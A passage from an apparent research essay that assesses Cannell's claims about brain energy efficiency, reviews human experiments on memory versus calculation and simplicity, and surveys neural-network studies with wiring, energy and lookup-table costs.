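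Cannell took the match between his figure and real wires as support for his model. He also noted that axons use a similar amount of energy per bit per unit of distance, although evolution and engineers arrived at it separately. But Byrnes's equations predict the same figure for chips without assuming any tiles. A similar explanation might apply to axons, since the channels in a neuron's membrane also have to respond reliably to a voltage despite thermal noise. In that case, the agreement shows that brains and chips share a method of switching, and other methods could use less energy.

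The tiles came from papers by the engineers Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov. A commenter on Byrnes's post looked up the papers and found that Cavin and Zhirnov used tiles to describe the densest possible circuit, in which each switch has to pass its output to several others nearby. For long wires, they used the same kind of formula as Byrnes.

A physicist with the username spxtr offered a counterexample, a 100-metre coaxial cable of a kind anyone can buy. Put in 1 watt of signal at 5 gigahertz, and just over nine tenths of it turns to heat along the way. According to the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, what arrives could still carry 160 billion bits a second. The loss is

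0.906 / (1.6 × 10¹¹ × 100,000) ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules,

or about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell's supposed floor of 10 is about 175 times higher.

Cannell replied that real devices using such cables need 1 to 5 femtojoules, and spxtr answered that those figures include the powered electronics at each end. The calculation uses the cable's theoretical capacity, so it shows that resistance in ordinary metal doesn't impose a minimum of 10, but not that anyone has built equipment that efficient. Cannell also pointed out that the cable is thousands of times thicker than the wires in a chip, and that he had meant his figure for very thin wires. In a comment on Byrnes's post, he said he regretted calling the figure "fundamental".

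One of Cannell's calculations holds up regardless, because it depends only on how much energy wires use today. Suppose a brain-sized network's 10¹⁵ bits of weights sit in memory 3 centimetres from the processor. At 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, reading them all once takes 3,000 joules, and doing so 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts, or 33 kilowatts at Byrnes's figure of 11 femtojoules. A brain keeps its weights in place and sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, which Cannell estimates is 10,000 times less data.

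### The prize contest

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced the prize in April 2023. He had found Cannell's analysis impressive and was puzzled that so few people had discussed it. The announcement drew over 100 comments. That July, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he gave $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil. Erdil had pressed both sides to state exactly where they disagreed and had suggested testing the claim on a cable. Cannell paid part of the prize money himself.

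The awards were for moving the argument forward, not for being right, and Gietelink Oldenziel described himself as a layman. Still, he went from supporting Cannell's views, and giving a talk on them, to being "much more skeptical". He thought the tile model was probably invalid, but he continued to find Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible and important.

That division seems right. The claim that physics sets a minimum near the brain's energy use has failed, because the wire model was wrong and the energy needed to erase a bit depends on the method. Without the wire energy, Cannell's minimum falls to between 0.1 and 1 watt, and even that depends on the doubtful 8-bit figure. Yudkowsky's claim of six orders of magnitude isn't established either, because nobody has shown that a machine could do a synapse's work with a few dozen erasures. The trade-off between size and speed doesn't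 depend on either claim.

### A large slow memory or a small fast one

Suppose each use of a synapse takes a fixed amount of energy. A fixed power supply then allows a fixed number of uses per second, and a machine can spread them over many synapses or concentrate them on a few. With 10¹⁴ uses a second and 5 bits per synapse, the choices include:

| Synapses | Uses of each per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|
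| 10¹⁴ | 1 | 62.5 terabytes |
| 10¹¹ | 1,000 | 62.5 gigabytes |
| 10⁸ | 1 million | 62.5 megabytes |
| 10⁵ | 1 billion | 62.5 kilobytes |

Cannell says that speeding up the brain's whole circuit a thousandfold would raise its power from 10 watts to 10 kilowatts, and a millionfold speedup would take 10 megawatts. He estimates that electronic circuits could run at millions of steps a second even at the very low voltages that neurons use. He therefore attributes the brain's slowness mainly to its energy budget.

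Cannell also calculated that a smaller or faster brain would get hotter than the sun's surface if it could lose heat only by radiation. A commenter pointed out that blood cools a brain and a heat sink cools a chip, so the radiation formula was irrelevant. Cannell said he had meant it only as the temperature without cooling. Cooling still constrains an animal, but a data centre can buy more of it, just as it can buy 10 megawatts of power.

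The table also leaves out two things about real brains. Energy limits how many synapses a machine can use each second but not how many it has, so a machine could keep most of a huge memory idle and run a small part of it very fast. A brain can't do this because its neurons can't fire much more than 1,000 times a second, however much energy they get, so its slowness is partly a limit of its materials. Idle synapses also use energy, so a large memory needs more energy in a brain than the table suggests.

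Cannell calls the large slow memory fundamentally more powerful than the small fast one. Besides his argument about storing a lifetime of input, he points out that primates, whales and elephants independently evolved large brains and lifespans of 40 years or more. Humans have about 20 billion neurons in the neocortex (the outer layer of a mammal's brain), long-finned pilot whales about 37 billion and elephants about 6 billion. This is some evidence that large memories are worth having, but not that they are better than fast ones, because all three groups inherited the same slow kind of neuron and natural selection had no fast kind to act on.

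Only the trade-off matters for the brain's priors, because what a brain tends to learn depends on the resources each of its options uses relative to the others. If every process in the brain used a million times the minimum energy physics allows, the ratio between the energy needed to store an answer and the energy needed to work it out would be the same as if every process were perfectly efficient. A superconducting wire could carry a neuron's signal without losing energy, but that is irrelevant to the priors because the brain has no such wires. The trade-off does affect the relative resources each option uses, and it helps explain why a creature with 20 watts and slow neurons would end up with a lot of memory for each computing step it can take. But this is evidence about the hardware that evolution produced, and it doesn't show whether people learn programs that exploit that hardware.

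### Cannell's forecasts in late 2026

Cannell's analysis led him to predict that AI would become more like the brain, reach human level only near the end of improvements in ordinary chips, and need something like human upbringing. He also wrote that language models would need somewhat more than 10¹⁴ parameters to roughly match people on benchmarks, and a thousand to ten thousand times as many words as a person learns from.

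Some later developments support his view. Neural networks dominate AI even more than they did in 2022. In the prize discussion he predicted that AI chips would end up using numbers of about 4 bits, much as synapses do, and the newest chips from NVIDIA and Google support 4-bit arithmetic.

The prediction about size looks wrong. By late 2026, AI models can do many software tasks that take skilled people a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Openly released models have around a trillion weights, a hundredth of Cannell's number. Leading companies don't publish the sizes of their strongest models, which could be larger. The hardware isn't very brain-like either, since most chips still fetch their weights from separate memory. Cannell estimated that a GPU used 30 times as much energy as a brain for a similar amount of arithmetic. The Rubin GPU has since closed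 that gap, at least at peak speed with 4-bit numbers.

He also expected software to have limited room for improvement, partly because he thought evolution had already made the brain's methods efficient. Yet the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen much faster than chips have improved, so AI had a lot of room to improve in ways other than better chips, whatever the physical limits are.

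Energy efficiency may not have been a serious obstacle in any case. Byrnes pointed out that an AI with human abilities would be cheap to run even if it used 1,000 times as much power as a brain. That is 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. He thought chips would run out long before electricity did.

Cannell's forecast about thinking speed is harder to check, because it compared a superintelligence with an artificial brain on the same hardware, and nobody has built such a brain to compare with a language model. A commenter noted that specifying the same hardware and clock rate also removes most of the ways one mind could be faster than another. The forecast did not rule out machines that think faster than people. In 2023 Cannell said that language models already absorbed text 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than people do, though they weren't yet that fast at producing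 new thoughts. At its best speed on a Rubin GPU, the 100-gigabyte model could now write about 30 to 60 times as fast as a person talks.

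## Do people look answers up or work them out?

If slow steps and plentiful memory make a brain more likely to use stored answers, people who repeat a calculation often enough should come to remember the answer instead of working it out. Psychologists have tested this with alphabet arithmetic, in which adding a number to a letter means moving that many places along the alphabet, so A + 2 = C is true and A + 2 = D is false. Adults can follow the rule at once, but they start with almost none of the answers in memory.

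### Twelve sessions of practice

*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) describes an experiment in which each person practised adding 2, 3, 4 or 5 to ten letters from one part of the alphabet. Each of the 40 sums appeared with a right answer and with a wrong one, and people judged each of the 80 equations 72 times over 12 sessions.

At first, people typically said that they counted through the alphabet, and their response times fitted this. Each extra letter they counted added 400 to 500 milliseconds to a base time of about a second. By the 12th session, extra letters added hardly any time. When people switched to unpractised letters in a 13th session, each extra letter again added about 400 milliseconds. They had apparently learned particular answers rather than a better way of counting.

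The switch was not an entirely fair test, because stepping through the letters A to J gives no practice at stepping through K to T. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that counting practice does carry over to new problems whose letters overlap with the practised ones.

### Memory races calculation

Logan's explanation is that people store a separate memory of every encounter with a problem. When the problem comes back, they start retrieving all those memories and calculating the answer at the same time, and can use whichever answer comes first. Neither calculation nor the retrieval of any single memory gets faster with practice, but the more memories there are, the more likely it is that one of them will be retrieved quickly.

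Dice work the same way. One die averages 3.5, but the lower of two dice averages about 2.5, and the lowest of four about 1.8. Each extra die helps less than the one before. Logan proved that for a broad class of races, the winning time falls according to a power law,

response time = a + b × N^(−c),

where N is the number of encounters, a is the time that no amount of practice removes, b is the time that practice can remove, and c is the rate of learning. For true equations that added 2, the best fit had a = 384 milliseconds, b = 2,052 and c = 0.317. The predicted time falls from 2.4 seconds at the first encounter to 0.9 at the 72nd, and about two thirds of that improvement comes by the eighth.

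Memory can quickly replace calculation as the usual source of answers. Logan simulated races between the two in which calculating an answer and retrieving a single memory each took around 400 milliseconds on average. Calculation finished first in 21% of races after 16 presentations of a problem and 16% after 32.

The curve fitted less well for sums that added 5. Response times for these sums dropped abruptly after about 24 presentations, and several people said they had deliberately memorised them because they were the hardest. Logan had also tried the task, and remembered G + 5 = L because G and L are his initials.

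Timothy Rickard found a clearer problem for Logan's theory in similar tasks. No single power law fitted people's overall times, but one fitted the trials on which they calculated and another fitted the trials on which they remembered. Rickard concluded that calculation and memory do not race in the way Logan described. Even so, people in his experiments had switched completely to memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem.

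### Counting gets faster too

Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues raise a more serious challenge in *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks Favors Counting over Retrieval*. They argue that practice mostly speeds up counting, and that the sums with the largest number made it look as if people were looking answers up. In the original data, each extra letter added 486 milliseconds in the first session and only 45 in the last. That is too fast for counting, since people need about 115 to 125 milliseconds per letter to recite the alphabet. But by the last session people answered the +5 sums faster than the +4 sums, which lowered the average increase per letter. Without the +5 sums, each extra letter added roughly 125 milliseconds in the last session, about the speed of reciting.

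Thevenot and colleagues trained 19 people for 25 sessions, twice as long as Logan had. On sums other than +5, the time per extra letter fell from 536 milliseconds to 217, which is still ample time for counting. An average like this could also come from people counting on some trials and remembering on others. However, six of the 19 never showed the drop in response time at +5, and each extra letter still took them 265 milliseconds at the end. Six others showed the drop consistently once it had appeared, and the remaining seven showed it intermittently.

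In a follow-up, *Individual Differences in the Evolution of Counting*, Dewi and Thevenot (2022) gave people new problems after 12 sessions of practice. Those who had never shown a drop for the largest number benefited from their practice immediately, as we would expect if they were still counting. Those who had shown a drop benefited only after two sessions with the new problems.

The best support for the speed argument in alphabet arithmetic is that people in these experiments memorised the longest sums first. Longer sums differ from shorter ones mainly in the number of steps, because "move five places" takes no more memory to state than "move two places", and each stored answer is a single letter. Suppose remembering an answer takes 500 milliseconds. If counting takes 472 milliseconds per letter, remembering is faster even for +2. Once practice cuts counting to 125 milliseconds per letter,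 remembering is faster only for +5 and above.

*A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) builds on this comparison by simulating a learner who counts or remembers depending on how long each should take, and who counts faster with practice. The model reproduced the finding that people memorise large sums early. It also reproduced the results of an experiment in which some people practised with neighbouring letters (A, B, C) and others with every second letter (A, C, E). The second group relied more on memory because their practice helped them less in moving from one letter to the next.

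The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, though. When Thevenot and colleagues added +6 sums to the set, the drop in response times moved from +5 to +6. Adding 5 still took the same number of steps, but it was no longer the hardest problem in the set, so people had less reason to single it out.

Psychologists have the same dispute about ordinary addition. Six-year-olds take about 400 milliseconds longer for each unit in the smaller number, while adults take only 20 milliseconds longer. One explanation is that adults remember 95% of the answers and count for the other 5%, which would average 20 milliseconds per unit because 5% of 400 is 20. *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting* (Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2020) defends the alternative, that adults count through small sums very fast and without noticing. *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old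 children* (Andras and Macizo, 2026) describes the debate as still heated.

Clear evidence that people remember answers rather than work them out would not by itself show that slow neurons are the reason. Each count in alphabet arithmetic takes 125 to 500 milliseconds, as long as a signal takes to pass through 12 to 50 successive stages of neurons. The slow step is therefore a deliberate mental act, and the time it takes may depend as much on how the brain organises attention as on how fast its cells fire.

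### What chess masters remember

Chess gives people far more practice than any laboratory can. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but are much better at picking good moves to examine. Masters could also look at a position for five seconds and rebuild it almost perfectly from memory.

Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test in *Perception in Chess* with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. After one look at a middle-game position with about 25 pieces, the master placed 16 correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The study had only three players, but its result agreed with de Groot's, and *Expert Chess Memory* later confirmed the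 method with new players.

The chess master was probably recalling familiar groups of pieces. He put pieces down in bursts, with pauses of more than two seconds between them, and pieces in the same burst tended to be related, for instance by defending each other. Recognising the whole position hardly helped. In a later test with nine positions from published games, he recognised four, and he placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those and 79% in the others.

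So the master's memory holds small patterns rather than whole positions, and he can combine them in positions he has never seen, much as someone multiplying large numbers combines the products of single digits. A common but disputed estimate is that masters know about 50,000 patterns. Specifying one of 12 kinds of piece on one of 64 squares takes 9.6 bits, so 50,000 patterns of five pieces would take about 2.4 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is tiny for a brain or a computer. If people rely on such patterns more than chess programs do, it is probably not because people have more room to store them.

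### Experts search as well

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, found that players plan further ahead as they gain expertise in a game where the goal is to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. De Groot's result had suggested that skill depends on patterns and hardly at all on looking further ahead. The four-in-a-row game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. Storing one bit for each would take 1,500 terabytes, two and a half times the highest of Olin-Ammentorp's estimates for the brain, so even this simple game is too big for the brain to store a complete table.

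The team built a model that scores a position by its visible features, such as three pieces in a row, and then searches through promising moves. They fitted the model to each person's choices to estimate how far ahead that person looked. The model also predicted, with moderate success, how long people took and where they looked on the board.

Thirty people played five sessions, and their ratings rose by 90 Elo points, enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. The researchers attributed 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features, and found no improvement in how people weighed the features. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, planning depth also increased with experience, but these players started out worse at weighing the features and improved at that too.

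The model fitted best when it searched four to six moves ahead, though it planned the later moves only loosely. More thinking time increased people's estimated planning depth, but they played no better, apparently because they overlooked more features.

Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, note that the game is relatively simple. The laboratory players had also played only about 100 games, while a chess master has years of experience, and early practice may improve search in a way that later practice does not. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that expertise consists only of accumulating patterns.

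### How many positions people and programs examine

A person could consider at most 900 chess positions in three minutes at Cannell's 200 milliseconds per mental event, and probably considers far fewer. David Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, or 11 million in three minutes. Stockfish, the conventional program it beat, examined about 60 million a second. AlphaZero made up for searching a thousandth as many positions by better selecting which moves to examine, which is roughly how de Groot's masters differed from weaker players.

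Programmers can switch off a Go program's search, which lets them measure the two contributions separately. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 when its network alone chose each move in a single pass. The lower rating is close to the 3,144 of the earlier program that beat the European champion Fan Hui, so a fixed number of layers can produce very strong play. But the ratings imply that the network alone would win only about one in 200,000 games against the full program.

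Human experts search far less than the programs, which fits the slow speed of human thought. But this doesn't show that people have a stronger built-in preference for patterns, because a program that could search only 900 positions would have to rely on patterns too.

### Reusing part of an earlier answer

Dasgupta and Gershman (2021), in *Memory as a Computational Resource*, propose that people save effort by reusing the results of earlier thinking. They apply this idea of reuse to mental arithmetic, mental imagery, planning and judgements of probability. The simplest method, memoization, stores an answer and returns it when the same problem comes up. But most problems never come back in exactly the same form. A more flexible method, amortization, uses many past calculations to train a network that can answer similar problems quickly.

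Three experiments on probability give some evidence that people reuse some of their earlier thinking instead of starting again. People answered two related questions about what a scene was likely to contain. The wording of such a question affects the answer. For instance, people asked about objects beginning with C give higher estimates if the question mentions a chair than if it mentions a canoe. The wording of the first question also affected answers to the second, as it should if people had reused some of their thinking about the first.

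Reuse saves time, but Dasgupta argues in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality* that it produces errors when a new question is unlike those a person has met before, and that many well-known biases in human judgement are errors of this kind. Hubinger worried that fast programs would have the same weakness.

Computer scientists invented memoization (storing results for reuse) for fast machines, because repeating work is wasteful at any speed. Slow steps make reuse more valuable, but evidence that people reuse earlier results doesn't show how slow their brains are.

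### Learning a rule from a few examples

Logan's participants knew the rule from the start, so their behaviour shows which of two available methods people use. But a learning prior also affects which method people find. Experiments on learning new categories test that more directly, and they mostly show that people look for something simple.

In *Learning and Memorization of Classifications* (1961), Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins showed people eight objects that differed in shape, colour and size, and asked them to learn which four belonged together. In one version, all four had the same colour. Another might group black triangles with white squares, and a third depended on all three features at once. People learned the one-feature grouping fastest and the three-feature grouping slowest. If they had only memorised the answers, they should have found every version equally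 hard, because each had eight answers to memorise.

Jacob Feldman tested many more groupings in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000). People found a grouping harder to learn when the shortest logical formula describing it was longer. If length is the number of times the formula mentions a feature, it is 1 for the easiest of Shepard's groupings, 4 for the black triangles and white squares, and 10 for the hardest.

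These results look like evidence of a simplicity prior, but a speed prior could explain some of them. A rule about colour is both short to state and quick to apply. The hardest grouping contains the objects with an odd number of the properties "black", "triangular" and "large", which is also a short description if the learner thinks of counting. People may find it hard because the rule takes several steps to apply, or because counting properties does not occur to them. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that simplicity is difficult to define, and whether the hardest grouping counts as complicated depends on the definition.

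Eugenio Piasini and colleagues measured the preference for simpler explanations in a task that relies less on verbal rules, in *How Occam's Razor Guides Human Decision-Making* (2023). People saw a cloud of dots and judged which of two shapes had produced it. A flexible shape can fit many different clouds, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. By a standard approximation, one extra adjustable parameter reduces the support from 10 dots by a factor of √10, so the flexible shape has to fit about three times as well to have equal support. People tended to choose the simpler shape, in ways that matched theories that penalize flexibility like this. They did so even when it made them less accurate, whereas some artificial networks did not.

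That persistence is better evidence for a built-in leaning than a preference that disappears when it stops being useful. But it doesn't show that only brains favour simplicity. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* argues that artificial networks also start with a leaning towards simple functions. Training can evidently override that leaning in some tasks.

People can also extend a rule well beyond the cases they have seen. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023) gave people 14 examples of made-up instructions that stood for rows of coloured circles. One word might mean a red circle and another "three times". Participants then interpreted new combinations correctly about 80% of the time, although they could not have looked up any of the answers in the 14 examples. An artificial neural network trained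 on many similar puzzles did about as well, so this ability does not depend on the brain's particular balance of memory and speed.

### Separating the task from the brain

People therefore seem to look for simple rules when a problem is new, and to rely more on memory once they have practised it. A single learner could do both, because only a rule helps with new cases and a stored answer saves time on familiar ones.

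Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues found in 2013 that the two-feature grouping in Shepard's task lost its advantage over some other groupings when the instructions did not encourage people to look for a rule. In alphabet arithmetic, people settled on different methods despite having the same kind of neurons and the same training. So some of what looks like a prior is a strategy, which people can change within an hour.

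A better test would give people examples that fit two rules, one short but slow to apply and the other longer but quick. New cases where the rules give different answers would show which rule people had learned. Repeating the test with and without a time limit would help distinguish a lasting preference for fast rules from a sensible response to a deadline.

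## Neural networks trained with costs on wiring, energy, memory or depth

Experimenters can give people a time limit, but they can't give them faster neurons or a smaller memory. They can make similar changes to artificial networks. For example, they can train two networks on the same task, penalize long connections or make lookup easy in only one of them, and compare what the two learn.

### What a network prefers before anyone adds a cost

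Ordinary neural networks are already biased towards some solutions over others. Chris Mingard and colleagues measured this bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). Their main examples were networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. A learner that started with all of these functions equally likely could not generalise, so after seeing the answers to 100 combinations, it would still have to guess the other 28.

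Networks with random, untrained weights computed functions with short descriptions far more often than if all functions were equally likely. This bias was strong enough to offset the much larger number of complicated functions. Much larger initial random weights weakened the bias, and networks trained from them generalised worse when the target function was simple.

A penalty on wiring or depth adds to a bias that the network already has, so separating their effects requires a control network trained without the penalty.

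### Making long connections expensive

In 2023 Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a simplified maze task. They gave each unit a position in a virtual space and made it harder to build connections between distant units. Gates Cambridge's *AI system self-organises to resemble brains of complex organisms* (2023), an announcement from a scholarship programme that helped to fund the work, reports two brain-like features. The networks developed hubs, which are units with many connections that carry information between other units. Single units also responded to several things, such as different locations in the maze, instead of specialising in one.

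Members of the same group explain the penalty in more detail in a follow-up. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, trained networks of 100 units to minimise

task error + γ × Σ (|w| × d × c),

where w is the weight of a connection, d is its length, c measures how easily signals can travel between the two units by any route, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The control networks had a penalty of γ × Σ |w|, so a strong connection was equally expensive at any length.

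A penalty like this acts exactly as a prior. If c is left out and the task error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answers, minimising the total finds the most probable weights for a learner that starts by giving each weight a probability proportional to e^(−γd|w|). If γ is 1, a weight of size 1 starts out 0.37 times as probable as a weight of zero when the units are one place apart, and 0.007 times as probable when they are five places apart.

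Sheeran and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of each kind on the maze task, at gradually increasing values of γ. Each network saw a goal for 20 time steps, had to remember it for 10, and then chose which of two options was closer to it. They also trained 100 networks of each kind, with units that produce spikes, to recognise spoken digits in English and German. They report on the maze networks that got over 90% right (guessing would get 25%) and the spiking networks that got over 45% right (guessing would get 5%).

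Both kinds of network became modular, meaning that their units formed groups with strong connections within each group and weaker ones between groups. The distance penalty made networks more modular on both tasks, but modules alone are poor evidence of such a penalty, because a plain penalty on connection strength also produced them. The networks differed more clearly in how connection strength related to length. Sheeran and colleagues found that the distance penalty concentrated the weight in fewer connections, which tended to be short, whereas strength was unrelated to length in the control networks.

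Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, used the layout of a real brain. Each of a network's 100 units stood for one region of the left hemisphere. The task was to remember a stimulus and respond when it reappeared among three later ones. The team trained 100 networks of each of three kinds:

| Network | Accuracy | Training rounds until performance settled |
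|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 92% | 4,019 |
| Inputs only to visual regions, outputs only from association regions | 74% | 21,150 |
| The same, plus a penalty based on distances in the brain | 76% | 11,729 |

Random guessing would give 33% accuracy. Restricting the inputs and outputs caused most of the drop in performance. Adding the distance penalty left accuracy about the same and cut training time by 45%. A constraint can therefore help a learner by ruling out arrangements that would slow its training, although the unrestricted networks still trained fastest and were the most accurate.

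The team then tested how well the five main patterns of activity in each network accounted for brain scans of 100 people doing a different memory task. They compared each network with 1,000 random sets of five patterns. Networks with the distance penalty scored 5.5 standard deviations above the random sets, while the other two kinds did no better than random. Part of that score came from neighbouring units behaving alike, and the rest came from the true layout of the regions. When the researchers retrained 200 networks with the regions' positions scrambled in a way that preserved this similarity between neighbours, the average score was still 3.4.

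Hubs and some long connections also appeared as these networks learned the task. But the penalty pushed the weights to fall off with distance in the pattern set by the brain's geometry, rather than penalizing length itself, so some of the resemblance to a brain was built in.

These experiments are good evidence that a penalty on distance changes where a network puts its connections, but much weaker evidence about which programs it learns. The networks in each comparison learned one task, and neither study reports testing them on new cases where two programs that fit the training data would give different answers. The placement of connections partly supports the prediction that penalising long connections favours programs whose parts communicate mostly with their neighbours, but nobody has shown that the penalty changes how a learner generalises.

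### Making activity expensive

In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) penalised a network's energy use. Predictive coding is the theory that the brain keeps predicting its sensory input, cancels whatever it predicted correctly and processes mainly what is left. Earlier models had this arrangement built in, and the researchers wanted to know whether it would also appear in a network trained only to save energy.

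The network had 784 units, one for each pixel of a small image, and received images of handwritten digits in numerical order, with 0 following 9. At each moment a unit received x from its pixel and p from the other units. Training minimised energy use, measured as the average size of x + p. The input from the pixels was fixed, so the network could save energy only by learning connections between units that made p cancel x.

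The network learned to predict the next digit and suppress it, and the suppression became more accurate as the sequence went on. On average, about 17 units specialised in prediction and 552 signalled errors. Disabling the prediction units stopped the network from improving over the sequence, while disabling the same number of other units had little effect.

As Ali and colleagues note, a network that minimises the sum x + p is predicting its input almost by definition, because the sum is smallest when p equals −x. The division into prediction units and error units emerged without being built in, but it was much weaker with colour photographs of objects, where networks of 3,072 units had about two prediction units on average.

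Their control networks raise another doubt. One kind minimised only the units' outputs. It reduced them greatly through strong inhibition everywhere, but the inhibitory connections used so much energy that the total went up. Another kind, which also had a penalty on the size of its weights, came close to the main networks in total energy using broad inhibition, without sharp predictions. Saving energy therefore doesn't force a network to predict. The outcome depends on which energy use the penalty includes, and Ali and colleagues left out the energy needed to maintain long connections.

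The networks were also trained only to keep their activity low. An animal has to act on what it sees, and the brain that uses the least energy while still letting it catch food might predict some things very precisely and ignore others.

### Giving a language model a lookup table

Hubinger's argument is about memory more than wiring, and the experiments on memory are much larger. An ordinary language model has no separate place to look up a fact, so it works the fact out from its weights each time, over several layers. In one example, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented only the country in its first layers, then the title, and identified the person at layer 6.

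A memory layer gives the model a table to consult. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced the usual calculation in up to three layers with a lookup in three steps:

1. The model turns its current state into a list of numbers called a query.
2. It compares the query with a large set of stored keys and picks the few that match best.
3. It adds up the values stored with those keys, giving more weight to better matches.

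The model learns both the keys and the values during training. Comparing each query with a million keys would take too long, so each key consists of two halves, one from each of two lists of 1,024. The halves combine to form 1,048,576 keys, but the model needs only 2,048 comparisons to find the best halves.

The lookup adds almost no arithmetic, so Berges and colleagues could compare models that did the same amount of computation. They started from a model with 373 million weights and added either a memory or a set of experts, as in a mixture-of-experts model. On a set of trivia questions, the original model scored 17.7, the one with experts 19.9 and the one with the improved memory 28.1, even though the memory model had fewer weights in total than the one with experts. Memory helped less on a test of everyday physical reasoning than it did with facts, with the three models scoring 67.5,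 68.9 and 71.2. Replacing more than three layers with memory made the model worse, because each replacement removed a layer that calculates.

Memory can also replace depth. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), which introduced the split keys, reported that a model with 12 layers and one memory outperformed a model with 24 layers and ran twice as fast. Under Hubinger's argument, a brain should also use memory in place of depth.

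The Chinese company DeepSeek tested a simpler table, called Engram, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026). Engram uses the last two or three tokens as an address. A fixed formula turns them into positions in several tables, and the model fetches the list of numbers stored at each position. Different phrases sometimes share a position, and the same phrase can mean different things, so the model compares the fetched numbers with the context and gives them less weight if they don't fit. In trained models, the fetched numbers got the most weight at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "by the way".

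The comparison was unusually well matched. Both of the main models had 26.7 billion weights, used 3.8 billion of them per token and read the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. One had 72 experts to choose from. The other had 55, and the weights this saved went into a table of 5.7 billion. A third model had a larger table of 18.5 billion weights:

| Test | No table | Table | Larger table |
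|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Facts about people and things (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

Scores improved on both recall and reasoning, and rose more on the reasoning puzzles than on the trivia. The team trained only one model of each design, so differences of a point or two could be noise, but the five-point gain on the puzzles is less likely to be.

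Cheng and colleagues explain this result by depth. The table identifies familiar phrases, which leaves less for the early layers to compute, so the network can start sooner on the other processing the text requires. By one measure of similarity, the fifth layer of the model with a table matched roughly the twelfth layer of the model without one. Recognising familiar groups of pieces may similarly leave a chess master more time to look ahead.

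The researchers also switched the table off in a trained model. It kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual questions but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. The model had evidently moved many of its facts into the table, even though it knew only slightly more facts than the model without one. (Switching off a part that was always on during training can also do damage of its own, so these percentages are rough.)

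With the total number of weights held constant, models did best with 20% to 25% of their spare weights in the table and the rest in experts. Models with much larger shares in the table did worse, because a table can't do calculations that depend on context. A mixture of memory and calculation also did best in the multiplication example.

These results support part of Hubinger's argument. When lookup takes little compute, trained models rely on it heavily and save steps. But the models used the saved steps for more reasoning, and this made them better at long calculations, whereas the argument about brains tends to present storing and calculating as alternatives. The tables also held fragments such as names and phrases rather than complete answers, and engineers decided in advance that there would be a table and how the model would address it.

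Engram is also evidence that a large memory can help even if it is slower to reach than a synapse. Its addresses depend only on the text, so a computer can start fetching an entry before the model needs it. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion weights in a computer's ordinary memory, outside the GPU, and the model slowed by less than 3%. The memory layers of Berges and colleagues don't allow this early fetching, because their queries depend on what the model has just calculated, and their speed depends almost entirely on memory bandwidth. The brain's advantage from storing memories where it computes is therefore greatest when it can't tell beforehand what it will need to remember.

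### Reusing layers, and trading width for depth

Looped models save memory by passing a signal through the same layers several times. Six layers used four times give 24 sequential steps with a quarter of the weights of 24 separate layers. Brains can also reuse synapses over time, but they can't use the same synapse in different places.

Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues studied networks that run the same few layers in a loop in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025). On artificial problems such as adding several numbers, these networks did nearly as well as an ordinary network with the same number of steps and many more weights. In language models, looping recovered much more of the benefit of extra layers on reasoning problems than on questions about facts.

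*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), by Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues, found the same division in larger models. Its looped models had 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights and matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion on many tests. In separate experiments with invented facts, looping did not let a model store more per weight, but it helped the model combine what it had stored. The looped models were small, but running one for four passes takes about four times as much arithmetic as a single pass.

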